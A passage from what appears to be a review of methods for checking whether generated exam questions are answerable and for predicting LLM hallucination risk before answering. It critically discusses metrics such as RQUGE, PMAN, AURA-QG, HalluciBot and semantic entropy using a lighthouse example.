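| Item | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ | Sum | Gate on H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long did Lunn keep the light?" Both 19 and 44 years are options. The key is 19, and the explanation describes Ada's service correctly. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Reject |
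| "How long did Tom Lunn keep the light?" The key is 44 years. The explanation calls Tom Ada's brother and converts 44 years into 538 months. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Keep and repair |
| "Who was keeper when the storm destroyed the cottage?" The key is Ada Lunn, but the explanation names Tom. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Keep and repair |

The question about an unspecified Lunn is twice as good as the question about Tom, judged by the sum. Yet a student can answer the question about Tom correctly and will only come across the slips afterwards, in the explanation. The Lunn question is unusable as written, because even a student who knows the passage perfectly has to guess which Lunn it means. An editor could fix it by adding "Ada", but the score of 0.25 doesn't indicate that it needs fixing.

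Changing the weights can correct the order. If ω₂ is greater than 0.5, it outweighs the other three weights combined, so every impossible item will score worse than every possible one. With ω₂ = 0.6, an impossible item scores at least 0.6 and any other item at most 0.4. However, a batch with a low average could still contain impossible items. At ω₂ = 0.6, a batch that averages 0.06 could have one impossible item for every nine flawless ones. With equal weights, a batch that averages 0.05 could have an impossible question in one item out of five.

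A gate makes answerability a requirement, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for failing it. The share of items that fail the gate should then be reported separately from the average of the other faults. A gate on H₂ alone does not ensure validity, because the item with the wrong answer key passes it.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions consistent with a persona, uses a fuller check. An LLM judge reads the question, the four options, the key and the material used to construct the item. It returns one of four verdicts: one option is best, several are equally good, none is acceptable, or there isn't enough evidence to decide. The judge may not rewrite anything. The item goes to a human reviewer if the verdict is anything but a single best option, if the judge's best option differs from the key, or if any of six further checks raises a doubt. A judge that read the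 lighthouse passage correctly would send both the ambiguous question and the one with the wrong key to the reviewer, giving a different reason for each.

The commercial judge used by Chen and colleagues works similarly. It scores each item on more than 100 criteria, grouped into dimensions such as factual accuracy and clarity, and the weakest dimension limits the overall score. An item passes only if its overall score is above 0.85.

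Each check can also reject good items. If an item must pass six independent checks, and each wrongly flags 5% of good items, together they reject 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of good items. A single check can be unstable too. When the judge in the Chen study rescored the same multiple-choice items, its pass or fail verdict changed for 6.2% of them. Sending flagged items for repair or human review loses fewer good items than discarding them.

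In *ActuBench*, Schmidt (2026) had a model repair flawed exam questions for actuaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted each question and its answer key, and a different model, o3, checked them for ambiguity, factual errors and missing assumptions. The verifier flagged roughly three in five items. The drafting model then had one chance to repair each flagged item, and about three quarters of the repairs passed a second check. About 15% of all items were still flagged after that, and Schmidt kept them in the pool with their flags.

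In earlier trials, the drafting model flagged far fewer items when it checked its own work. This fits the view that a model tends to miss its own errors, but a high flag rate could also come from a verifier that is too strict. Telling these explanations apart would require human verdicts on the flagged items.

### Answering the question and comparing with the key

The H₂ indicator requires someone or something to count the valid answers. In practice, most automatic measures of answerability have relied on simpler tests.

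The oldest scores compare the generated question with a reference question that a person wrote for the same passage. Nema and Khapra (2018), in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*, argued that counting shared words doesn't measure answerability, because losing a name from a question matters more than losing "the". They added a score that rewards keeping the important parts, such as the question word and the named entities. It still needs a reference question and penalises a good question that asks about something else.

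Word overlap with a reference question can score an unsupported question above a sound one, as an example in *RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) shows. A passage says that Warsaw has some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe and is home to the Children's Memorial Health Institute. The reference question asks where some of the best medical facilities in East-Central Europe are. BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, gives 0.80 out of 1 to a generated question that changes "East-Central" to "West-Central", although the passage doesn't support it. BLEU gives only 0.07 to a sound question about where the institute is. The paper's own metric, also called RQUGE, gives the altered question 0 and the sound one 1.

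It does this without a reference question, in two steps:

a_c = QA(q_c, D)

κ = S(q_c, a_c, a_r, D)

A question-answering model reads the passage D and answers the candidate question q_c. A second model, trained on human ratings, then compares this answer, a_c, with the intended answer, a_r, and gives a score κ from 1 to 5 (rescaled to 0 to 1 in the example). *AnswerQuest* (2021) uses a simpler comparison, the F1 score of the model's answer against the intended one. Word-level F1 penalises differences in wording, as exact match does, but gives partial credit for partly matching answers.

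*Automatic Answerability Evaluation for Question Generation* (Wang, Funakoshi and Okumura, 2023) criticises RQUGE on two main grounds. RQUGE's answering model takes its answer from a stretch of the passage, so it can't handle a question whose answer is "yes" or "no". RQUGE is also meant to measure overall acceptability, so a low score doesn't show whether the question is unanswerable or just badly worded. The paper's alternative, PMAN, gives a language model the passage, the question and the key, and prompts it to answer the question itself first, then compare its answer with the key and reply YES or NO. The score for a set of questions is the share that get a YES.

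The three researchers first tested PMAN on questions they had made unanswerable by swapping in a question and key from an unrelated passage. GPT-4 rejected all 50 of those whose answers weren't "yes" or "no", but such mismatches are easy to spot because the passage is about something else. In a more realistic test on 100 questions written by models, the researchers judged that the key didn't answer 52 of the questions, and GPT-4 approved 11 of those.

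All of these measures test whether the question leads to the key, which isn't quite the same as answerability. For Q5, a good answering model gives "Tom Lunn" but the key is "Ada Lunn", so the question gets a low score although it has a determinate answer. Q3 is ambiguous, but it can get full marks if the answering model reads "Lunn" as Ada, as the question's writer did, because its answer then matches the key. This seems especially likely when the same model writes and answers the question. A low score can also mean that the question was too difficult for the answering model.

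A question can also lead to the key without testing whether anyone has read the passage. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, therefore had people and models answer German reading questions twice, once without the text and once with it. They define:

text informativity = accuracy with the text − accuracy without the text

Answerability is the share of questions readers get right with the text, and guessability is the share they get right without it. Text informativity is the difference, so if readers get 90% right with the text and 65% right without it, the score is 0.25. With human readers, text informativity was 0.29 for questions written by people, 0.26 for questions by GPT-4 and 0.19 for questions by Llama 2. GPT-4's questions were highly answerable but often easy to guess, mostly because they asked about well-known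 events in the news.

Säuberli and Clematide also looked at why readers answered some items incorrectly even when they had the text. The most common reason was a wrong answer key, particularly when the generating model had marked an option as correct although none was. The next most common were unclear options, then insufficient evidence in the text. Accuracy with the text therefore measures several parts of validity at once, and wrong keys can lower it more than missing information does.

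### Asking whether the passage is enough

A more direct approach is to ask a language model whether the passage settles the question, separately from whether the key is correct. For Q5, the model should find that the passage supports exactly one answer, and comparing that answer with the key would show that the key is wrong. For Q3, it should find two answers. The four verdicts in *HEART-Bench* make this distinction, as long as the judge doesn't treat the key as correct. The prompt warns the judge that the key is there for review and may be incorrect.

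The result of such a check depends on what the judge is asked. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer questions with and without the passage, and an LLM judge rates each answer from one to five stars. They don't ask the judge whether the passage is sufficient, but treat a high rating with the passage as a sign that the question is answerable. A low rating without the passage marks the question as "uncommon", their term for a question that goes beyond what the model learned in training.

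Because the rating scores one answer at a time, it can't detect that a question is vague enough to allow several good answers. In one of the paper's examples, a generated question asks about the significance of the gold dollars that the mint at Dahlonega produced in 1860. The model's answer with the passage is that the mint struck only 1,566 of them. Its answer without the passage is that they were among the last coins struck there before the Civil War, and both answers get five stars.

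The right question to ask a judge also depends on the item's format. A judge can compare the four options of a multiple-choice item, but the key to a fill-in-the-blank item has to list every acceptable word, and the judge has to think of any that are missing. The outside judges in the Chen study differed most from the commercial one on this point. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 fill-in items that the commercial judge had passed, 12 of them because the key was incomplete. Requiring exactly one valid answer would be wrong for such items, since several words may fit the blank.

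### AURA-QG: no reference question and no key

K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *AURA-QG*, score a set of questions using only the source document. Their method needs no reference questions, no keys and no LLM judge. It first divides the document into units. Sentences and whole lists form the core units, and short runs of sentences and single list items serve as extra candidates. For each question, a fast model finds the units closest in meaning, and a second model of the kind used to rank search results scores how relevant each one is. A question counts as answerable if its best unit scores above 2.5. The set then gets four scores:

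- Answerability: the share of questions with a best unit above the threshold.
- Coverage: the share of core units that at least one question addresses.
- Non-redundancy: one minus the share of questions that point to the same unit as another question.
- Structural entropy: how evenly the questions are spread over forms such as "what", "why" and "how".

The answerability score measures whether the document contains something relevant to the question, not whether it contains the answer. Q4 asks when the tower reopened after the storm of 1911 damaged it. The sentence about the storm mentions the tower, the storm and the year, so it could easily score above the threshold even though it contradicts the question's premise. For Q3, the sentence about Ada's nineteen years should match well. The method requires only one good match, so it can't detect that the sentence about Tom also fits. Without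 a key, it can't detect the error in Q5 either.

K and colleagues also chose the threshold of 2.5 because it best balanced the scores among the six values they tried. Higher thresholds lowered answerability and coverage but improved non-redundancy. An answerability of 90% therefore doesn't mean that readers could answer 90% of the questions. The score is more useful for comparing two sets of questions on the same document. In 18 of 24 such comparisons, the combined scores favoured the set that most human judges preferred.

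Comparisons between different kinds of text are harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions without intermediate steps, answerability was 87% to 96% for car manuals but 41% to 57% for fiction. K and colleagues attribute the difference to dialogue and to facts that stories leave implicit. Gemini may have written worse questions about fiction, or the relevance model may have been worse at finding the answers. K and colleagues intend the method only for factual questions and exclude those that need inference, so it isn't suited to Q2.

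Scoring the whole set does reveal problems that no score for a single question could. When Gemini wrote questions from entire car manuals, 96% counted as answerable, but they covered only 6% of the core units. The entropy score is less helpful because its adjustment for length favours larger sets. Where SE is the ordinary entropy in bits, |Q| is the number of questions and |C| is the number of possible question forms, the adjusted score is

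SE × (|Q| / |C|) ÷ (SE × (|Q| / |C|) + |C|).

The five lighthouse questions have an entropy of about 1.92 bits. With eight possible forms, their adjusted score is 0.13. Forty questions with the same mix of forms would score 0.55.

### Hallucination in keys and distractors

A high hallucination score isn't necessarily bad for a distractor, which is a wrong option in a multiple-choice item. *Can Large Language Models Generate Reliable Test Items?*, a study presented at the April 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), compares items written by language models and by people, using RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools. According to its abstract, the models' keys (correct answers) were less hallucinated than the human ones, but their distractors were more hallucinated. The gap in factual accuracy between keys and distractors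 was wider in the models' items, and the two were less strongly correlated. The abstract doesn't name the models or the metric, and it gives no figures, so the size of these differences is unknown.

A distractor is supposed to be false, although the abstract treats the uneven accuracy as a weakness of the models. *Unsupervised Distractor Generation via Large Language Model Distilling and Counterfactual Contrastive Decoding* (2024) applies an automatic "Faithful Score" to the original RACE items, reports about 78 for keys and 10 for distractors, and treats a low score as desirable in a distractor. By that standard, a wider gap between keys and distractors could be an improvement. A distractor that the passage fully supports would be a second correct answer, which would make the item an Impossible Question under H₂.

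A distractor can also be too obviously false to be useful. If Q1 asks when the lighthouse opened, 1902 is a good distractor because the date appears in the passage, while 1066 would fool almost nobody. The passage supports neither as an answer, so a score that measures only support would rate them the same. Schmidt's verifier requires each distractor to be false, to be plausible, and to reflect a different misconception. It flagged just under half of the sets on the first pass.

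## Can hallucination risk be predicted from the question alone?

An estimate of hallucination risk is most useful before the model answers, while a system can still search for sources, ask the user what they mean or reword the question. At that point, the estimate has to come from the question alone. Researchers have built predictors that do this better than chance, but most of them predict how often a particular model gets a question wrong, which can happen for many reasons besides a fault in the question.

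### HalluciBot and its labels

Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024), in *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, built a classifier called HalluciBot from 369,837 questions in 13 existing test sets. Extractive questions came with a passage, multiple-choice questions came with options, and "abstractive" questions came with neither. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote five rewordings of each question and then answered each of the six versions once. A program compared the answers with the reference answer by approximate string matching. The risk of a question is

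p = wrong answers ÷ 6.

Suppose the model reads the lighthouse passage and answers the six versions of Q2 with "24 metres" four times and "30 metres" twice. Two of the six answers are wrong, so the risk is 2/6, or 0.33. However, HalluciBot's main version is trained on a cruder yes/no label, which is "yes" if any of the six answers is wrong. Q2 therefore gets the same "yes" as a question with six wrong answers.

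This label is strict because one wrong answer across six versions of a question is enough for a "yes". Even if a model has a 90% chance of answering each version correctly, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. About a third of the "yes" questions in the test set had only one or two wrong answers. Watson and colleagues also trained predictors to estimate the exact number of wrong answers, and the best was right for 40.7% of the test questions. Always predicting zero would have been right for 40.3%, although the training gave extra weight to rarer labels, which can lower accuracy on the common ones.

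The rewordings raise the measured risk. When gpt-3.5-turbo answered the original wording six times, all six answers were right for 56% of questions, compared with 44% with the rewordings. Watson and colleagues wanted this variety because a model may have memorised a test question in its original wording. But they told the model to rewrite each question in "radically different ways", which can change a question's meaning. If Q1 became "When did work on the lighthouse begin?", the passage would no longer contain the answer, and any answer other than 1871 would count as a hallucination.

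Watson and colleagues left out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 for a similar reason. They couldn't determine whether a reworded question would be answerable from the passage, and they also found it hard to tell when a model was refusing to answer. An abstention on an answerable question normally fails the string match and counts as wrong, so the risk is an error rate. It overstates how often a model hallucinates if the model often abstains.

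### How well HalluciBot predicts

HalluciBot is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model that Watson and colleagues used to classify text. It takes the question and a tag for the format as input, without the passage or the options. On the test set, its accuracy was 69.5% and its F1 score was 76.0%.

The F1 score is less impressive than it sounds, because 59% of the test questions have the label "yes", and a program that always said "yes" would get an F1 score of about 74%. That program's accuracy would be only 59%, so HalluciBot's ten-point lead in accuracy is better evidence that it has learned something. HalluciBot caught 83% of the "yes" questions, but its precision of 70% implies that it also flagged about half of the questions that gpt-3.5-turbo had answered correctly all six times.

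Much of the predictive power comes from the format tag, which raised F1 on the validation set from 66.5% to 76.8%. This makes sense, because gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on SQuAD questions was 59 points lower without the passage. When Watson and colleagues switched the scenario from abstractive to extractive for 948 questions that HalluciBot had flagged, HalluciBot reclassified 60% of them as safe. Its input doesn't include a passage, so the tag could produce this change even if no relevant passage existed.

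The test results also say little about open questions. Multiple-choice questions made up 94% of the test set, and the rest were abstractive.

### The rewriting test

Watson and colleagues proposed using HalluciBot to improve questions before a model answers them. They had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite the flagged questions, either without guidance or with HalluciBot's estimates as feedback. In best-of-n selection, the model wrote several versions, and the researchers used HalluciBot's score to choose one. Some runs used a variant of HalluciBot that also predicts whether the six answers will agree with one another.

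| Rewriting method | Reclassified as safe by HalluciBot | Multiple choice: any generated answer correct | Open questions: similarity to the reference (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, no guidance | 14.8% | 92.9% | 41.7 |
| One rewrite, guided | 30.2% | 94.3% | 46.9 |
| Best of n, guided | 50.6% | 95.2% | 47.4 |
| One rewrite, guided, with agreement | 31.9% | 90.2% | 57.5 |
| Best of n, guided, with agreement | 51.4% | 95.7% | 55.9 |

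Best-of-n selection among rewrites raised the share of questions reclassified as safe from 30.2% to 50.6%. This increase doesn't show that the questions improved, because HalluciBot both selected the rewrites and classified them as safe or not. Selecting the best-scoring of several candidates normally raises the score even if the candidates are no better.

The accuracy column is better evidence because it compares answers with a reference. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, from 94.3% to 95.2%, though that is probably more than noise if the test covered all of the roughly 10,000 flagged multiple-choice questions.

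This is partly because there was little room to improve. A multiple-choice question counted as correct if any of the generated answers was right. Five independent random guesses would include the right answer on 76% of questions with four options and 97% of questions with two. In the earlier simulation, gpt-3.5-turbo got at least one of six answers right on 92% of all multiple-choice questions without HalluciBot.

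The accuracy column also requires only one right answer, whereas HalluciBot's "safe" label means that all six should be right. If a rewrite raised the number of correct answers from one in five to five in five, that would be a large improvement for a user who sees a single answer, but the question would count as correct both times. The test therefore doesn't show whether the reclassified questions became much safer. The average accuracy of a single answer, before and after rewriting, would be more informative.

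One comparison in the table suggests that lowering the predicted risk doesn't reliably produce more correct answers. Adding the agreement prediction to a single guided rewrite slightly raised the share of questions reclassified as safe, but multiple-choice accuracy fell from 94.3% to 90.2%, below the result for unguided rewriting. Similarity on open questions improved, so the effect depended on the question format.

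### Which features go with risk?

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, used the same number of questions to look for features that accompany wrong answers. For each question, they had gpt-4o answer six paraphrases that scored at least 0.85 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, a check that the HalluciBot paper doesn't describe. They called a question "safe" if none of the six answers was hallucinated, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. This keeps more information than HalluciBot's yes/no label. The table shows the results beside the older ones.

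| Format | gpt-3.5-turbo: all six right | gpt-4o: safe | gpt-4o: borderline | gpt-4o: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 69.0% | 69.0% | 23.0% | 8.0% |
| Multiple choice | 47.4% | 47.0% | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| Abstractive | 32.9% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 44.5% |

The shares of safe questions are almost equal, which is surprising because gpt-4o is the stronger model. Differences in the paraphrases and the grading may have offset its advantage, so the table is not reliable evidence of whether newer models carry less risk.

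The study describes each question by 17 yes/no features, such as whether it lacks specificity, contains a negation or makes its purpose clear. An LLM assigns these labels. The statistical model also includes a few numerical measures, such as length. Each feature or measure has a coefficient β, and their weighted sum for a question is η. The model is

log [P(Y ≤ k) ÷ P(Y > k)] = τₖ − η,

where Y is 0 for safe, 1 for borderline and 2 for risky, k is 0 or 1, and τ₀ and τ₁ are the cut-offs between categories. A yes/no feature multiplies the odds of a worse category by e^β, and the model assumes that this multiplier is the same at both cut-offs.

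Answerability has the strongest association with lower risk. Its coefficient is −1.106, so its odds ratio is e^−1.106, or 0.331. This ratio applies to the odds of a question being risky, not the probability. If a question without the feature has a 20% chance of being risky, its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.331 gives odds of 0.083, which is a probability of 0.083 ÷ 1.083, or about 8%. If the starting risk were 50%, the same odds ratio would lower it to about 25%.

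Lack of specificity, by contrast, was associated with higher risk, with an odds ratio of 2.38, which would raise a 20% risk to about 37%. Several features that make questions harder for people had little association with risk, such as rare words (odds ratio 1.10) and specialised subject matter (1.00).

Two measures of nearly the same thing have opposite associations with hallucination risk. "Clause complexity", which an LLM labels, has an odds ratio of 1.76, but the number of clauses, which a parser counts, has an odds ratio of 0.77. These figures come from a version of the statistical model that doesn't adjust for the test set or format, so they may partly reflect differences between kinds of question.

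The presupposition label is also too broad to identify questions with a false premise. The LLM applied it to 87% of the questions. Both Q1 and Q4 presuppose something, but only Q4 presupposes something false.

### Why the odds ratio for answerability isn't causal

Watson and colleagues don't claim that making a question answerable would reduce its risk by the amount above. To estimate that effect, they would need answerable and unanswerable questions that were otherwise alike. They checked for such questions by using each question's other features, test set and format to predict the probability that it was labeled "answerable". If that probability is close to 0 or 1, there are few comparable questions with the opposite label.

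Watson and colleagues report no effect for answerability because, for most questions, the other features and the source nearly determined the answerability label. Only 34% of questions had a probability of that label between 5% and 95%, compared with 81% for lack of specificity. After weighting the questions to make those with and without each feature comparable, they estimate that lack of specificity raises the probability of a risky label by about 21 percentage points, and complex clauses by about 10. These estimates are causal only if the model includes every important difference between the groups.

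A more basic problem, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is often impossible to change a question's answerability without changing its meaning. Replacing "Lunn" with "Ada Lunn" makes Q3 answerable, but it also picks one of two questions the asker may have had in mind.

The answerability label is doubtful because it may measure whether a question looks answerable rather than whether it is. Under the instructions, an answerable question must have a verifiable answer, based on the supplied context or widely known facts, and can't be a matter of opinion or speculation. But the printed prompt has a place for the question and none for a passage. An LLM that sees only the question could easily label Q4 answerable, because nothing in the wording shows that the storm left the tower undamaged. The LLM also labelled about 25,000 questions, or 7%, unanswerable, even though every question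 needs a reference answer for the grading to work.

The same version of gpt-4o labelled the features and answered the questions. If it lacks an obscure fact, it may label a question about that fact unanswerable and also answer it wrongly. This would produce an association between answerability and risk even if the question were sound. An LLM judge grades the answers, so errors shared by the labeller and the judge could strengthen the association further. Having people label a sample of questions with the passages available would help separate these explanations.

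### A formula that seems to run backwards

The grading formula in the study has another problem. For each answer, it calculates

h = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × fuzzy match + 0.1 × BLEU,

where the judge's verdict is 0 or 1 and the other two terms measure how closely the answer's wording matches the reference. An answer counts as hallucinated if h is above 0.5. But a close match with the reference is normally a sign of a correct answer. The study's appendix, which explains how the weights were chosen, doesn't reverse any of the terms. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, use the same formula and weights as a measure of correctness, so that a low score indicates hallucination.

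Given the weights, h is at least 0.6 if the judge's verdict is 1 and at most 0.4 if it is 0. The two wording terms can never move an answer across the threshold of 0.5, so the judge's verdict alone determines every label. The meaning of the labels therefore depends on whether a verdict of 1 means "correct" or "hallucinated".

If the score means "correct", the risk labels are reversed, and the odds ratio of 0.331 would mean that answerable questions are riskier. This is unlikely, because gpt-4o would then have done best without a passage and worst with one. The shares labelled safe also closely match the shares that gpt-3.5-turbo answered correctly in the HalluciBot study, which used plain string matching. The paper most likely describes the score incorrectly, in which case the odds ratios keep their stated direction.

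### Can the features guide rewriting?

If the 17 features predict risk, they might also help a system choose how to reword a question. Cho and colleagues tested this on gpt-4o with QueryBandits. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, receives a reward for each choice and gradually favours those that have brought higher rewards. Here the options were to paraphrase the question, simplify it, resolve vague references, add detail or define its terms. The reward was the correctness score above.

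Across 16 combinations of test set and format, average accuracy was 68.1% without rewriting and 76.6% with the best bandit that used the features. No fixed rewriting method averaged more than 68.2%, and always adding detail lowered accuracy to 61.9%.

The gain of 8.5 points was measured on questions selected to be sensitive to wording. For each one, gpt-4o had answered the original correctly but got one to three of five rewordings wrong. Ordinary questions may therefore benefit less. In preliminary runs on unaltered benchmark questions, rewriting rarely improved accuracy, which Cho and colleagues attribute to memorisation of the benchmarks.

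It's also unclear how much the features contributed. EXP3, a bandit that doesn't use them, reached 75.6%, only one point less than the best bandit. Another type of bandit improved more with the features, from 72.2% to 76.6%. The EXP3 result is hard to explain. Picking the best fixed method for each of the 16 combinations would average only about 69%, and a bandit that uses no information about the individual question shouldn't be able to beat that by almost seven points. Until someone explains the difference, the results are weak evidence that the features indicate which rewrite a question needs.

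Cho and colleagues also report that the best bandit beat the unaltered question 87.5% of the time, a figure that also appears in an earlier version of the work, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). Accuracy without rewriting was already 68.1%, so at most 31.9% of the answers, not 87.5%, could change from wrong to right. The reward includes similarity in wording, so a rewrite can win by bringing a correct answer closer to the wording of the reference.

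### Predicting risk from inside newer models

The models in the studies above are no longer current, and a predictor trained on one model's mistakes may not work for another. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly, using a prompt that explicitly names that model.

Another approach is to read the answering model's hidden states after it has processed the question but before it writes anything. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tested this on five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B. They sampled ten answers per question and defined risk as the share of wrong answers. Unlike HalluciBot, they kept each question's wording fixed, so their measure doesn't include errors caused by paraphrasing.

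They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the share of the ten sampled answers that were wrong. Earlier probes had usually learned whether the model's single most likely answer was wrong, which can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over many different wrong answers. Its most likely answer is right, so the earlier probes' label is 0, but the risk of a wrong answer is 0.7. If the ten samples are independent, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of the true risk, but it can be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.16 when the true risk is 0.5.

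The probe also learns how much weight to give each word in the prompt. This worked much better than averaging over all the words, and much better than predicting from only the question's length or the model's stated confidence. On SQuAD, training on the share of wrong answers raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma-4-E2B. These AUROCs are high enough to be useful, but each probe was trained for one model and one set of questions, so the results don't show how well a probe would work on unfamiliar kinds of question.

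Seeing the answer usually still improves the prediction. On SQuAD, the best method that could inspect the answer beat the best advance prediction by 0.5 to 10.8 AUROC points (on a scale of 0 to 100). On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the gap reached 13.9 points. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest that more of the uncertainty arises during generation when a question needs longer reasoning.

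*HALP* (2026) reports that hallucination risk can also be detected in advance in eight models that answer questions about images. The most informative internal signals differed between architectures, so a probe may need to be redesigned as well as retrained for each new model.

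## Do the scores tell an unanswerable question from a hard one?

The scores mostly don't distinguish unanswerable questions from hard ones. Both kinds can draw wrong answers at the same rate, and a risk predictor trained on error rates learns only that rate. The odds ratio linking answerability to lower risk isn't conclusive, because an LLM supplied the answerability labels. Scores based on repeated answers are also limited, because answers can agree or disagree for reasons unrelated to whether the question is sound.

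| | The model's answers are consistent | The model's answers are scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Knowledge: Q1 always gets "1871". Stable error: Q2 always gets "30 metres". | Ignorance: an obscure birthday gets a new date each time. Several valid answers: "Name one keeper" gets "Ada" or "Tom". |
| Unanswerable | Shared fabrication: every answer describes a software package that doesn't exist. One reading: Q3 always gets "19 years". Abstention: Q4 always gets "The storm didn't damage it". | Ambiguity: Q3 gets "19 years" or "44 years". Guessing: "Who designed the tower?" gets a new name each time. |

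"Name one keeper" counts as answerable here because the passage settles which answers are acceptable. Both columns contain answerable and unanswerable questions, and a consistency score shows only the column. Each type of score misreads different cases:

| Score | Low although the answer is false or the question is faulty | High although the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of repeated answers | Stable errors, shared fabrications, and ambiguous questions that the model always reads the same way | Questions with several valid answers |
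| Token probabilities | The same cases, if the model gives its answer a high probability | Questions with several valid answers, or one answer with many wordings |
| Comparison with the passage | Ambiguous questions, since the passage supports "19 years" for Ada | True answers that the passage doesn't contain |
| Comparison with the key | False answers that match a wrong key | Right answers that contradict a wrong key |
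| Risk predicted from the question | Faulty questions that the model usually answers as the key expects | Hard questions that the model happens to get right |

### Scattered answers: ignorance, variety or ambiguity

Suppose a model asked to name one keeper outputs "Ada Lunn" half the time and "Tom Lunn" half the time. The semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and every answer is right. An even split between 24 and 30 metres on Q2 also gives 0.69, but half the answers are wrong. An even split between 19 and 44 years on Q3 gives the same entropy, but the question itself is flawed.

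Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They had GPT-5 write three versions of each question: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several right answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" accepts either faction. Human annotators checked and corrected the questions, which left 539 sets of three. The team computed 16 uncertainty scores for answers from five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. An LLM judge graded the answers and, on the vague questions, accepted only a request for clarification.

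Each score was evaluated by rejecting the answers it rated most uncertain, step by step, and tracking the quality of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is 0 if the score does no better than random rejection and 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly. The table gives the average PRR over the five models for four of the scores. Semantic density combines probabilities with similarity of meaning, and stated confidence is the confidence the model reports in its answer.

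| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did best on clear questions with one right answer. Semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its PRR when questions had several valid answers, and about as much when they were vague. Several valid answers raise the uncertainty score. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N right answers, each has probability 1/N and a negative log probability of ln N, so four right answers give 1.39 even though all of them are right. Vague questions lowered the score, because the models almost never responded with a clarifying question and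 instead answered one reading confidently. Their uncertainty was therefore lower than on clear questions that they got wrong.

The PRR of stated confidence varies widely between models, which the averages hide. On clear questions with one answer, it was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures may not apply to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because Goloburda and colleagues tested none.

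### What a score can infer from the answers alone

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the scores work well on clear questions and stop working on others. Let p be the model's distribution over answers with different meanings, and p* the true distribution. They define epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's ignorance, as

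KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y) ÷ p(y)].

If there is only one right answer, y*, the epistemic uncertainty reduces to −ln p(y*). The right answer can't be more probable than the model's most probable answer, so if no answer to Q2 has a probability above 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Scattered answers to a question with one right answer therefore prove that the model has some epistemic uncertainty. Consistent answers are probably right if the model rarely gives a wrong answer high probability, but no formula can guarantee that they are right for a particular question.

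The proof fails when a question can have several right answers. For any distribution p over K answers, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true distribution equals p. If the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, that probability is at most 1/K, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least ln K. Because p is the same in both cases, no function of p can separate them. For example, an even split could match the true distribution when the answers are Ada and Tom, but it shows ignorance when they are two heights. A score can separate these cases only if it uses information from outside the answers, such as the passage or the wording of the question.

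Tomov and colleagues also report that existing scores fell to nearly random performance on two sets of questions with several true answers. That result depends on how they define the target. They estimate p* from how often facts occur together in text. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they estimate probabilities of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that always answered "heat" would never be wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty would be infinite because it gives the other two answers no probability. That mismatch doesn't matter to someone who needs only one acceptable answer. The results from Goloburda and colleagues are more relevant to that user, and they show the scores becoming less accurate but staying well above random.

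The earlier benchmark *MAQA* (2024) reports that uncertainty scores lost much more AUROC on questions with several answers than on ambiguous ones, and suggests that most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. In the newer experiment, 13 of the 16 scores also lost more to valid variety than to ambiguity.

### Consistent answers that are false

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats reliably. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same criticism of most uncertainty methods, which it calls unsupervised clustering. How often such errors occur is an empirical question.

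In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They asked Mistral, Llama and Gemma models each trivia question six times, and counted a question as known if all six answers matched the key. When they then changed the surrounding prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be truthful, the models got 3% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

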